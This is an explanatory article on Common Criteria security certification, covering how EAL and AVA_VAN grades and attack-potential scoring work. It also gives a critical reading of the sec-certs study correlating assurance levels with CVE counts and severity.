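# Do higher Common Criteria assurance levels lead to fewer exploited vulnerabilities?

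## What a Common Criteria certificate says and what its levels grade

Common Criteria (CC), or ISO/IEC 15408, is the international standard that independent laboratories use to evaluate the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems, office printers and passport chips. Six governments developed it in the 1990s to replace separate American, Canadian and European standards, and some government buyers require a certificate. Many certificates carry a grade, the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which runs from EAL1 (least rigorous) to EAL7 (most rigorous). Vendors generally spend more money and time to earn higher grades. Do products with higher grades later have fewer vulnerabilities that attackers exploit?

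In the largest study so far, *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues found almost no link between a product's assurance level and the number of its publicly listed vulnerabilities. They did find a moderate link between higher levels and less severe vulnerabilities. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether higher levels lead to less exploitation.

### From Security Target to certificate

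The Tarn 40, a firewall invented for this example, runs version 3.2 of its vendor's software. The vendor wants to sell it to a ministry that buys only certified firewalls, so it first defines the Target of Evaluation (TOE), the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. The vendor includes the packet filter, the administrator's console and the encrypted tunnel between offices, but leaves out the web portal through which staff log in from home.

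Next the vendor writes the Security Target, which states what the laboratory will evaluate, against which threats and under which assumptions. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes its structure. The Security Target opens with a security problem, made up of threats, policies and assumptions. A threat might be that an attacker tries to intercept the product's communications. A policy might require the owner to archive audit logs every seven days. An assumption might be that the device is in a secure area where outsiders cannot touch it. From these the vendor derives objectives and assigns each one to the product or its environment.

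The vendor then turns the product's objectives into requirements from two catalogues in the standard. Functional requirements describe what the product does, such as keeping an audit trail, encrypting traffic or identifying users. Security assurance requirements set graded standards for the evidence and checking behind those functions, such as design documents, user guidance, tests and vulnerability analysis.

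How much an evaluation tests depends heavily on which objectives the vendor assigns to the product's surroundings. The Tarn 40's vendor could list administrator login as a function of the firewall, which the laboratory would then test, or declare that the customer's staff directory handles login, which would make it an assumption that nobody tests. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, describes this in *SoK* as a recurring way for evaluations to go wrong. Each delegation may be reasonable on its own, but enough of them leave the laboratory little to evaluate.

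Vendors rarely write their security requirements from scratch, because common classes of product have a shared template called a Protection Profile. The United States scheme applies exact conformance, which means the laboratory evaluates the product against one Protection Profile, with nothing added or left out, and the certificate carries no EAL. The Tarn 40's vendor uses a European scheme instead and aims for EAL4+. The plus sign means that at least one requirement has been added to EAL4 or raised above it.

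The laboratory's evaluators follow the vendor's guidance to set up the firewall in the evaluated configuration, the exact settings and environment to which the certificate will apply. They check the design documents against the Security Target and run tests. Patel gives two examples. In one, the Security Target lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods), but the evaluator counts only nine when watching the device negotiate a connection. In the other, the evaluator presents the device with a broken chain of digital certificates to see whether it refuses the connection for the right reason. The evaluators also look for vulnerabilities and try to break in. Their effort depends on the attack potential the product must resist, which is a points score for how demanding an attack is. They record all of this in an Evaluation Technical Report.

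A certification body, usually a national agency, reviews the laboratory's report. In Japan's scheme, which is typical, third-party facilities evaluate the product and the agency independently confirms their results, according to IPA's *IT Security Evaluation and Certification* page. In the European Union the reviewers are changing because an EU-wide scheme, the EUCC, is replacing the national ones. atsec's *one year of eucc* describes this change. atsec is a laboratory company with long experience of the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, and it now has a certification arm with its own EUCC projects.

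If the reviewers agree with the laboratory, the scheme issues the certificate and publishes the Security Target and a short Certification Report. The more detailed Evaluation Technical Report stays private. The Tarn 40 then joins the public list of certified products. Under the rules on the Common Criteria portal's *Certified Products* (2024) page, it stays there for five years unless someone extends the certificate. By the time a product is listed, its vendor has typically spent months or years and hundreds of thousands of dollars on the process.

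The ministry knows from the certificate that an accredited laboratory and a certification body found that version 3.2, in the evaluated configuration, met the requirements in its Security Target. The certificate does not cover the staff portal, version 3.3, or version 3.2 after an administrator turns on an old encryption method to support an old laptop. Nobody promised that the firewall was free of vulnerabilities. Patel observes that much of the later disappointment with certified products looks predictable given these limits.

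### What each level adds

An EAL is a predefined package of assurance requirements. The table shows the packages in version 3.1 of the standard, which most certificates of the past decade use. It omits the requirements for how the vendor manages versions, delivers the product and secures its premises. The last column gives the grade, from 1 to 5, that each package requires for AVA_VAN, one of the assurance requirements.

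| Level | Design evidence from the vendor | Testing | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic description of the security interfaces | Evaluator's own tests on a sample of interfaces | AVA_VAN.1: search of public sources, then penetration tests; attacker with basic attack potential |
| EAL2 | Adds a security architecture and an outline design by subsystem | Adds the vendor's test results; evaluator repeats a sample | AVA_VAN.2: adds the evaluator's own analysis of the design documents; same attacker |
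| EAL3 | Fuller interface and subsystem descriptions | Vendor's tests cover all the interfaces and reach the subsystems | As EAL2 |
| EAL4 | Complete interface specification, design down to modules, source code or its hardware equivalent | As EAL3 | AVA_VAN.3: analysis also draws on the source code; enhanced-basic attacker |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal notation in place of plain prose; well-structured internals | Tests reach individual modules | AVA_VAN.4: methodical search; moderate attacker |
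| EAL6 | Mathematical model of the security policy; full mapping from design to source code; simpler internals | Complete tests of each interface; analysis of the order of tests | AVA_VAN.5: attacker with high attack potential |
| EAL7 | Formal specification of interfaces and formal high-level design | Tests reach the implementation itself; evaluator repeats all the vendor's tests | As EAL6 |

The steps between levels are uneven. From EAL2 to EAL3, and again from EAL6 to EAL7, the vendor writes and tests more, but the hypothetical attacker stays the same. Evaluation first includes source code at EAL4 and formal mathematics at EAL6. Janovsky and colleagues, citing earlier work by Beckert and others, note that the high levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the implementation, so an ordinary programming mistake can remain even when the formal model is sound.

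The plus sign after an EAL can represent a difference of more than a whole level, which is lost when products are sorted by the number alone. The Common Criteria portal lists both the firewall software FortiOS 7.0.7 and the Waterfall WF-500, a gateway that lets data pass in only one direction, as EAL4+. Fortinet's plus stands for a procedure for handling reported flaws. Waterfall's includes AVA_VAN.5, the top grade of vulnerability analysis, which is otherwise required only from EAL6 up.

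A level grades how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims set out in the Security Target. Suppose a rival of the Tarn 40 holds a certificate at EAL2, and its vendor, unlike the Tarn 40's, included the staff portal in the TOE. Evaluators examined fewer parts of the Tarn 40, but in more depth. An attacker who comes in through the Tarn 40's portal reaches code that no evaluator examined, while the rival's portal code received a light examination. It is hard to say which product the ministry should prefer without knowing where attackers will try first.

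Sun and colleagues make the same point in general terms: all products at one level meet the same assurance requirements, but their functional requirements can differ, so a higher level need not mean a more secure product. They add that if two products have the same security features in their Security Targets, the one with the higher level is more secure. This may well be true, but it goes beyond the definition of an EAL. It is a prediction about products in use, and vulnerability records are one way to check it.

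The prediction has a reasonable argument behind it. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the standard assumes that a product will most likely be secure if its developer works correctly. A vendor who has to describe every interface and hand over source code may find mistakes while doing so, and an evaluator with the source code can find more. But a level belongs to an evaluation, and one product can go through several. FortiOS 6.2.7 appears on the portal's list at EAL4+ in October 2021 and again in January 2022 with no level, as compliant with a Protection Profile, so a flaw in it counts both against EAL4+ and against products with no level. The Fort Fox data diode, another one-way device, has a certificate from Singapore at EAL4+ and a later one from the Netherlands at EAL7+, apparently for the same hardware versions.

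### Three things "fewer vulnerabilities" could mean

Researchers who want to test the prediction depend on three public records, each of which measures something different.

The most basic record of vulnerabilities is the list of CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which numbers every disclosed vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database adds the names and versions of the affected products, which lets researchers match entries to certificates. A product's CVE count depends partly on attention and disclosure habits, because popular products draw more researchers and some vendors publish every flaw they fix while others publish few. Janovsky and colleagues point out that the smart-card industry does not use the list as its main reporting channel, so a chip with no CVEs may have had its flaws handled privately.

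Severity comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose base score runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst rates how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or an unwitting user's help, and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The formula turns these ratings into an exploitability term and an impact term and usually adds them. If the Tarn 40 had a flaw that let anyone on the internet take over the device without a password, exploitability would be 3.9 and impact 5.9, for a base score of 9.8. If the attacker could reach the same flaw only from the device's local console, exploitability would drop to 2.5 and the score to 8.4. The base score does not reflect whether, or how widely, attackers are exploiting the flaw.

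Since November 2021, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a vulnerability when it has a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and a clear remedy such as a patch. This is the closest public record to what a buyer worries about, but it leaves out attacks that nobody detected and many from before 2021. Some of the best-known certified operating systems were already out of use by then. The entries also don't show how many victims were attacked.

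The claim that higher levels make products safer contains three hypotheses. The count hypothesis is that products at higher levels have fewer vulnerabilities, which can be tested with CVE entries. The severity hypothesis is that their vulnerabilities are less serious, which can be tested with CVSS base scores. The exploitation hypothesis is that attackers exploit fewer of their vulnerabilities, and testing it requires evidence from the known-exploited catalogue or incident reports.

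The number and severity of a product's vulnerabilities do not fully determine whether attackers exploit them. A firewall with forty minor CVEs, none of them exploited, is better to own than one with a single CVE, rated 9.8, that a criminal group has used against hospitals. Attackers also choose targets for what they give access to, so a firewall at the edge of a ministry's network is worth more effort than an office printer certified at the same level. Evidence for the count or severity hypothesis therefore gives the exploitation hypothesis some support but cannot settle it.

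### How many certificates carry a level

The public record of certificates is large enough to study. The sec-certs *Common Criteria* search page, which grew out of the study by Janovsky and colleagues, lists 6,995 active and archived certificates, with entries into June 2026. *CC Statistics 2024*, from the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec, is more useful for the split by level. It reports 382 products certified in 2024, down from a record 470 in 2023.

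| Level | Products in 2024 | Share in 2024 | Share over 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 48 | 13% | 20% |
| EAL4 | 61 | 16% | 21% |
| EAL5 | 75 | 20% | 18% |
| EAL6 | 49 | 13% | 9% |
| EAL7 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Protection Profile, no EAL | 148 | 39% | 32% |

The largest group of certificates has no level, and whether a certificate has one depends mostly on which country issued it. In 2024, none of the 73 products certified by the United States scheme had an EAL, and neither did 31 of Canada's 33. France and Germany issued 117 certificates, all with a level. Levels taken from a database may be misleading, because the sec-certs listing shows EAL1 for some American certificates, including one from June 2026 for a Juniper network switch, although the American scheme stopped using levels years earlier.

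A certificate's level can also count for less abroad. More than thirty countries recognise one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Under this arrangement, they treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2, unless the product also conforms to a Protection Profile that the member countries developed together.

Smart cards and security chips are the largest product category, with 32.8% of all certificates in sec-certs' *Common Criteria* statistics. Network devices make up 13.9%, multi-function office machines 11.1%, firewalls and other boundary protection 4.2%, and operating systems 3.9%. jtsec, which sorts products somewhat differently, puts chips and cards at 29% and network devices at 8%.

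These types are spread unevenly across the levels, which is a serious problem for any simple comparison. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products build on one another, reports that 97% of smart-card certificates are at EAL4 or higher. In 2024 the most popular Protection Profile was the one for security chips, with 80 products, followed by the one for network devices, with 57. The network device profile is also the most common in North America, where certificates almost never carry an EAL. Comparing high levels with low ones would therefore largely mean comparing passport chips with office equipment and general-purpose software, and it would leave out many internet-facing firewalls and routers because they have no EAL.

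## How evaluators look for vulnerabilities and rate the attacker

Most of a Common Criteria evaluation checks whether the product matches its paperwork. In vulnerability analysis, the evaluator instead looks for flaws that an attacker could use, and can fail the product for having one. The standard labels this requirement AVA_VAN and grades it from 1 to 5. This is the most direct way that higher assurance levels could lead to fewer exploited vulnerabilities, because the vendor has to fix what the evaluator finds or go without the certificate.

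Evaluators everywhere follow the same method, set out in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists this edition as current, with a set of mandatory corrections. The method is also an international standard. The newest edition of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), revises the evaluators' tasks and makes the previously advisory annex on vulnerability assessment binding. The tasks and points below come from the 2022 *Common Methodology*.

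### From public search to verdict

The evaluator of the Tarn 40, the invented firewall from the previous section, first installs version 3.2 and checks that the setup matches the Security Target. The evaluator then searches public sources, such as mailing lists, security forums and lists of known vulnerabilities, and adds any flaw reported in this firewall to a list of potential vulnerabilities.

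From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the evaluator also looks for flaws that nobody has reported. They read the vendor's specifications and design documents and form hypotheses about what might be wrong. The methodology offers five headings to think under:

- **Bypass:** a forgotten debugging port might lead around the Tarn 40's login.
- **Tampering:** an oversized command might corrupt the firewall's memory, or a flood of events might fill the audit log.
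- **Direct attack:** someone might simply guess the administrator's password.
- **Monitoring:** the time the firewall takes to answer might give away part of a secret key.
- **Misuse:** the manual might lead an honest administrator into an unsafe setting.

The evaluator ranks these hypotheses by how likely the flaw is to exist, how much effort an attack would take and how much control it would give the attacker. The evaluator then uses the ranking to decide what to test first.

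The evaluator can drop a hypothesis without testing it if the product's assumed surroundings rule it out. For example, if a firewall's Security Target assumes a locked server room, the evaluator excludes attacks that involve opening the case and records the reason. A customer who keeps the firewall in a shared cupboard is still exposed to those attacks.

Next the evaluator tries the remaining attacks. They write up each penetration test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it, and they can add unplanned tests when something behaves oddly. They don't have to pursue attacks that are too demanding for the attacker set by the grade. They often estimate the effort a full attack would take instead of carrying it out.

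The product fails if that attacker could successfully carry out any attack. A flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit is a residual vulnerability, which the evaluator describes in the unpublished Evaluation Technical Report. A vendor who hears of such a flaw may well fix it, but the product can still pass without the fix.

National schemes add their own rules. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) says evaluators should search the public databases again if 30 days or more have passed before the final report. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses this body, asks them to report only residual vulnerabilities that the next stronger category of attacker could exploit, reasoning that evaluators will mostly not recognise ones that are harder to exploit.

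### What changes from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5

| Grade | Included in | What the evaluator searches | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Adds specifications, design and security architecture | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | Adds a selected part of the source code, and academic research | Enhanced-basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | All the design evidence and source code supplied, following a plan set in advance | Moderate |
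| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | As AVA_VAN.4 | High |

Evaluators test a product against the same attacker at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, so the same flaws would make it fail at either level. It is more likely to fail at AVA_VAN.2 because the evaluator looks in more places.

At AVA_VAN.3, both the search and the assumed attacker change. The public survey now covers not only reports about the product but also attacks on the technologies inside it, and it includes conference papers and university theses. The evaluator also reads some of the source code, guided by what the methodology calls areas of concern. One such area might be an interface so complicated that it probably contains a mistake, even though the evaluator can't yet name one. If the vendor keeps the source code secret, the evaluator may consult it only to follow up such concerns, but if it is public, the evaluator has to assume that attackers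 have read it too.

At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator can look wherever they suspect a vulnerability. From AVA_VAN.4 upward, they must plan in advance which evidence they will examine, how and why, and the plan must cover everything the vendor supplied about the design. This should make it harder to overlook parts of the product that seem uninteresting.

Evaluators do not look for weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself, whatever the grade of the analysis. They check in other parts of the evaluation that the vendor has implemented the algorithm correctly.

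### How an attack gets its points

To decide whether an attack is within an attacker's reach, the evaluator adds up points for five factors. The total is the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for a week; 2 for a fortnight; 4 for a month; 7 for two months; 10 for three; 13 for four; 15 for five; 17 for six; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
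| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes both finding the flaw and carrying out the attack. A proficient attacker knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying protocols and can devise new attacks. Restricted knowledge is what the vendor shares under confidentiality agreements. Only particular teams inside the company have sensitive knowledge, and only a few individuals have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access to the product or how many copies they need. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and "moderate" means less than a month and fewer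 than a hundred copies.

| Total | Attack potential | A successful attack fails the product at |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | every grade |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | no grade |

Suppose the Tarn 40 is under evaluation at AVA_VAN.3, the grade that comes with EAL4, and it has two flaws. The first is in the code that handles the encrypted tunnel between offices. An attacker buys a second-hand Tarn 40, finds that one malformed packet lets them run their own program on it, and sends the packet to the ministry. The second flaw is that the firewall takes very slightly longer to answer for some values of its secret key, so an attacker who times enough answers can reconstruct the key and read the ministry's traffic.

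| Factor | Malformed packet | Timing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Four weeks: 4 | Seven weeks: 7 |
| Expertise | One expert: 6 | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public manuals: 0 | Design notes that the vendor gives partners in confidence: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Tunnel open to the internet: 0 | Three weeks of probing the ministry's own firewall: 4 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer: 0 | Ordinary computer: 0 |
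| **Total** | **10, enhanced-basic** | **20, high** |

The Tarn 40 fails its evaluation because of the malformed packet. The timing attack wouldn't make it fail, since a product at AVA_VAN.3 only has to withstand attacks of up to 13 points. The evaluator would record the timing flaw as a residual vulnerability, and the vendor would have to fix it only at AVA_VAN.5. If the vendor had aimed for EAL2 or EAL3, the firewall could have passed with both flaws, including the one that lets a stranger on the internet take it over.

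Small changes in the estimates can change the verdict. If the expert had needed ten weeks to find and use the malformed packet, elapsed time would have added 10 points, for a total of 16, and the Tarn 40 would have passed at AVA_VAN.3 with the flaw in place. The consequences for the ministry would have been the same, and the flaw could still have had a CVSS base score of 9.8, because that score does not include how long a flaw took to find. So even an evaluation done perfectly at AVA_VAN.3 can leave very severe vulnerabilities in a product if they are hard enough to find.

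Also, only the first attacker has to discover the vulnerability. Once someone publishes a working tool for the malformed packet, a layman can use it within a day, and the score falls from 16 to 0. The Common Criteria methodology notes that freely distributed tools can substitute for expertise, but the evaluator can only score the attack as it appears at the time of the evaluation.

An attack also scores points if it requires secret knowledge of the product. For example, a proficient person might be able to finish an attack in a day with an ordinary computer, but only with design details known to a few of the vendor's engineers. The attack scores 3 for expertise and 11 for knowledge, and the total of 14 is enough for the product to pass at AVA_VAN.3. If the design leaks, the same attack scores only 3, and the product would fail at any grade.

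Evaluators give no points for an attacker's motivation, although the methodology lists it as part of attack potential. The vendor is supposed to consider it earlier, when choosing which grade to aim for. The same flaw therefore gets the same score in a ministry's firewall as in a bakery's, even if far more people would spend ten weeks attacking the ministry's. Evaluators also score flaws individually, and the methodology warns that flaws that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination.

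The methodology states that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. One of its examples is also slightly inconsistent. Users of a system choose a PIN of at least four different digits, and runs such as 4321 are forbidden. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit PINs without repeated digits, or 5,026 excluding the 14 runs. An attacker who can make 60 guesses an hour needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. The example gives this attack 1 point and describes it as too easy to rate as basic. The accompanying table counts everything from 0 to 9 points as basic, although the product would fail under either rating.

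A standards proposal on the site of BSI, the British standards body, criticizes the table as too generic because it has to fit every type of IT product. The proposal also describes how laboratories can use the score to set aside a research paper if its attack needs more points than the target grade. This saves time in an evaluation that should take only a few months, but a rough estimate can then rule out an attack before anyone tries it.

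Two competent evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether an attack takes eight weeks or nine, and that alone changes the rating by three points. In *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) studied Common Criteria and an aviation software standard, interviewed 18 experts, and found that the instructions for judging a product's design leave evaluators much room for interpretation. The points table is more precise than those instructions, but evaluators still use judgement to make the estimates that go into it.

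### Why the EAL number can mislead

The FortiOS and Waterfall certificates show that laboratories can test one EAL4+ product at AVA_VAN.3 and another at AVA_VAN.5. An operating system at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.3, for example, has to resist only attackers with enhanced-basic attack potential, while a smart card at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 has to resist attackers with high attack potential. On the general scale, a product open to the 20-point timing attack would fail at AVA_VAN.5 but pass at AVA_VAN.3.

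Sorting products by EAL can misrank the strength of the attacker they were evaluated against. The smart card at EAL4+ is evaluated against a stronger attacker than a product at plain EAL5, which includes only AVA_VAN.4.

The EU's certification rules for digital identity wallets, which Lexaris reproduces, call for this combination in the hardware that protects a wallet's cryptographic keys: an EAL4 evaluation with vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) interprets the scoring method specifically for smart cards. It draws on the card industry's experience and covers matters such as the effort needed to remove a chip's packaging. A card's points are therefore not directly comparable with a firewall's.

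The EUCC, the EU-wide scheme, avoids part of the problem by grading certificates on AVA_VAN. Under the regulation on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, AVA_VAN.1 and 2 count as "substantial" assurance and AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 as "high". This puts the emphasis on the attacker, but the bands are so wide that the operating system and the smart card would both be "high". To find out whether tougher vulnerability analysis leads to fewer exploited flaws, researchers would do better to sort products by AVA_VAN grade than by EAL or either label.

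### Where the search falls short

Patel has sorted the ways in which Common Criteria evaluations fail into a taxonomy. It draws on the standard and its methodology, the public Security Targets and Certification Reports, earlier research, and Patel's own work as an evaluator. Its nine classes follow the order of an evaluation:

1. The vendor draws the boundary of the TOE in the wrong place.
2. The product cannot meet the Protection Profile that the vendor chose.
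3. The product behaves differently from what its Security Target claims.
4. The documents and test records do not support the verdict.
5. The vendor cannot account for cryptographic parts that came from other companies.
6. Testing is thin where the product is hard to test.
7. The vulnerability analysis is shallower than buyers imagine.
8. Customers cannot follow the setup instructions, or never see them.
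9. The product and its settings change after certification.

Patel traces seven of these to decisions that vendors could have made differently. Patel attributes the other two, shallow vulnerability analysis and change after certification, to the way evaluation works.

The argument about vulnerability analysis is that a real attacker can keep searching until they find a flaw, while an evaluator has to stop. The evaluator works to a deadline, relies heavily on public sources and considers attacks only up to a set attack potential. The methodology can prescribe each step of a functional test, but for unknown flaws it can only prescribe searching, hypothesising and testing. The depth of the search therefore depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and on commercial pressure, since the vendor chooses the laboratory.

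Patel's standard example is a certified PIN-entry device. Researchers bypassed its protections by making a hole in the case and attaching a paperclip to an internal communication line. A points table doesn't help if nobody on the evaluation team thinks of such an attack. A higher grade doesn't guarantee security either, as researchers have also broken keys generated by chips that had passed evaluation against the strongest attacker.

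This seems right, but it applies less to the higher grades. Patel mainly describes evaluations against Protection Profiles in the United States, where the evaluator surveys public sources and tests whether a basic attacker could exploit what turns up. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the methodology also requires evaluators to search the design for unreported flaws, and from AVA_VAN.4 they must do so systematically. No grade gives them a way to tell when they have searched enough, so they can still miss easy flaws, but there is reason to expect fewer of these at the higher grades.

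The taxonomy also can't show how often any of this happens, and Patel doesn't claim that it does. Patel worked at one laboratory under one national scheme between 2019 and 2021, and reports having the least hands-on experience with the vulnerability analysis class. The taxonomy is best read as an informed explanation of how a certified product can end up with exploitable flaws.

According to Patel, the public survey reliably finds simple flaws and known vulnerabilities in third-party software if the vendor honestly lists the product's components. Without the list, an old encryption library can go unnoticed because the evaluator doesn't know to look it up. The 2022 methodology makes a list of third-party components part of the evidence from AVA_VAN.2 upwards, but not at AVA_VAN.1, where the evaluator depends most on public sources.

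## Certificates matched to vulnerability records: what the correlations show

If evaluators at the higher levels find more flaws and vendors fix them, products at those levels should later have fewer or less severe entries in public vulnerability records. Janovsky and colleagues tested this on the whole public collection of certificates, in a study released as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Computers & Security* in 2024. Patel, whose taxonomy describes how evaluations fail but not how often, recommends this kind of data for measuring rates.

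### Linking certificates to vulnerabilities

The team downloaded the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria portal, along with the Security Targets, Certification Reports and later maintenance reports. They converted about 10,700 PDF files to text and used 472 search patterns to extract details such as the assurance requirements each product had met.

Linking a certificate to its vulnerabilities was harder, because the portal and the US National Vulnerability Database have no product identifiers in common. The database attaches each CVE to standardised product entries, with separate fields for vendor, product name and version. A certificate has only a free-text title, such as "Tarn 40 Firewall Appliance, software release 3.2" for the invented firewall from the previous sections. The team wrote a program to compare the two:

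1. It keeps only database entries from the vendor named on the certificate.
2. Among these, it keeps entries whose first two version numbers agree with the title, so a certificate for version 3.2.1 can match an entry for 3.2.
3. It measures how similar each entry's name is to the title by counting the letters one would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other, regardless of word order.
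4. It accepts the entries above a set similarity and assigns their CVEs to the certificate.

The team set the threshold so that nearly 90% of matches would be right, because a stricter one would have lost too many real matches. Two team members then independently checked 100 randomly chosen certificates that the program had matched. They judged 89% of the matches correct and found no wrong matches for 81% of the certificates. The program matched 684 certificates, 13% of the collection. Of these, 362 (88 active and 274 archived certificates) had at least one CVE.

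About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public on the date of the certificate, and the other 59% became public later. Vendors may have patched the known flaws before the evaluation, but the public documents don't record which patches the laboratory's copy included. The correlations cover only the vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid, about 40% of all the vulnerabilities.

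### The correlations

Janovsky and colleagues compared levels with vulnerabilities using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order). Suppose five firewalls, at EAL1 to EAL5, have 9, 12, 4, 6 and 1 CVEs. Ranked from the fewest CVEs to the most, they come 4th, 5th, 2nd, 3rd and 1st. If d is the difference between a product's two ranks and n is the number of products, then

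ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The differences are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 4, and their squares add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. In this example, higher levels mostly go with fewer CVEs. Tied products share the average of their ranks, which makes the formula slightly longer. The method suits assurance levels because it uses only their order and doesn't assume that EAL4 is twice as good as EAL2.

The team calculated ρ between each assurance measure (the EAL and nine individual assurance requirements) and two outcomes, the number of CVEs and their average CVSS base score. The table gives the main results. Each p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as negative as the one observed if no negative relation existed. The team treated p-values below 0.01 as significant.

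| Requirement | ρ with number of CVEs | p | ρ with average severity | p | Certificates listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | 0.16 | −0.28 | 0.00004 | 2,927 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | <0.001 | −0.34 | <0.001 | 2,606 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | 0.085 | −0.33 | <0.001 | 2,419 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | 0.002 | −0.29 | <0.001 | 3,321 |
| Interface specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | <0.001 | −0.24 | <0.001 | 3,371 |
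| Version control, methods (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | <0.001 | −0.35 | <0.001 | 2,578 |
| Version control, items covered (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | <0.001 | −0.35 | <0.001 | 2,583 |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | +0.06 | 0.994 | +0.14 | 0.952 | 1,684 |

The EAL has practically no correlation with the number of CVEs. Seven of the nine individual requirements have statistically significant correlations with the number of CVEs, but they are tiny. With 2,606 certificates, even the ρ of −0.08 for AVA_VAN is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its square is 0.0064, so a product's AVA_VAN grade accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the CVE ranking.

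Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong, which seems too generous. The rank correlation between EAL and average severity has a magnitude of 0.28, so the two share about 8% of their rank variation (0.28² = 0.078). If someone picked two of these products at random, the one with the higher EAL would have the lower average severity roughly six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

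The figure of 2,927 certificates can't apply to this result. For a rank correlation, researchers usually get the p-value from the statistic

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

A correlation of ρ = −0.28 with a p-value of 0.00004 (t ≈ −4.0) implies a sample of about 190 certificates. With 2,927 certificates, the p-value would have been below 10⁻⁵⁰. Products without CVEs probably dropped out of the severity comparison because they have no average score. The 2,927 certificates are the sample for the comparison of CVE counts.

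These 190 certificates are also not independent, because one product can hold several certificates for successive versions, and the same CVE can count against each of them. The p-value therefore understates the uncertainty, although the severity results are strong enough that chance alone is still unlikely to explain them.

The comparison includes only products with CVEs, so it would also miss any products that a tough evaluation kept free of published flaws. Average severity is an awkward measure too, because a vendor can lower it by publishing more minor flaws. A product's worst score would avoid that problem. The sec-certs *Vulnerability analysis* notebook calculates a correlation with the worst score but leaves it out of the final table.

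Simple correlations also can't separate the effects of individual requirements, because an EAL raises many of them together, so a vendor with a high grade in one usually has a high grade in the others. The two requirements for version control, which concern how carefully the vendor keeps track of its own files, have slightly stronger links to severity than AVA_VAN, which covers the search for vulnerabilities. One would expect AVA_VAN to stand out if that search made the difference.

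### The positive correlations

In Janovsky and colleagues' table, flaw remediation, which grades the vendor's procedures for handling reported flaws, correlates positively with the number of CVEs (ρ = +0.06) and their average severity (ρ = +0.14), although they write that they found no positive association. They tested only for negative relationships, and in such a test a positive correlation gets a p-value close to 1 however strong it is.

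A test in the opposite direction would give a p-value of 1 − 0.994 = 0.006 for the number of CVEs, which is below the team's threshold of 0.01. A two-sided test would give 0.012, just above it. For severity, the p-values would be about 0.05 and 0.10. So there is some evidence that products with more demanding flaw remediation have more CVEs, and weaker evidence that those CVEs are more severe.

Vendors with good procedures probably have more recorded vulnerabilities because they publish more of their flaws, not because the procedures make their products worse. This reporting bias could affect every row of the table, because vendors that pay for higher levels may also be more open about flaws.

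### Missing chips and false zeros

Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards and security chips out of the correlations. They had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in this category, ROCA and Titan, which affected 23 certificates. Since chip makers mostly report flaws through other channels, the team decided that the public database could not represent the category.

Excluding smart cards was probably the right choice, because including more than a thousand highly graded chips with almost no CVEs would have produced a negative correlation whether or not evaluation had made them safer. But it also removed most products at the upper levels. *Chain of trust*, a later study by the same group, reports that smart cards make up 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above. The results therefore apply mainly to software and network equipment, which include few highly graded products.

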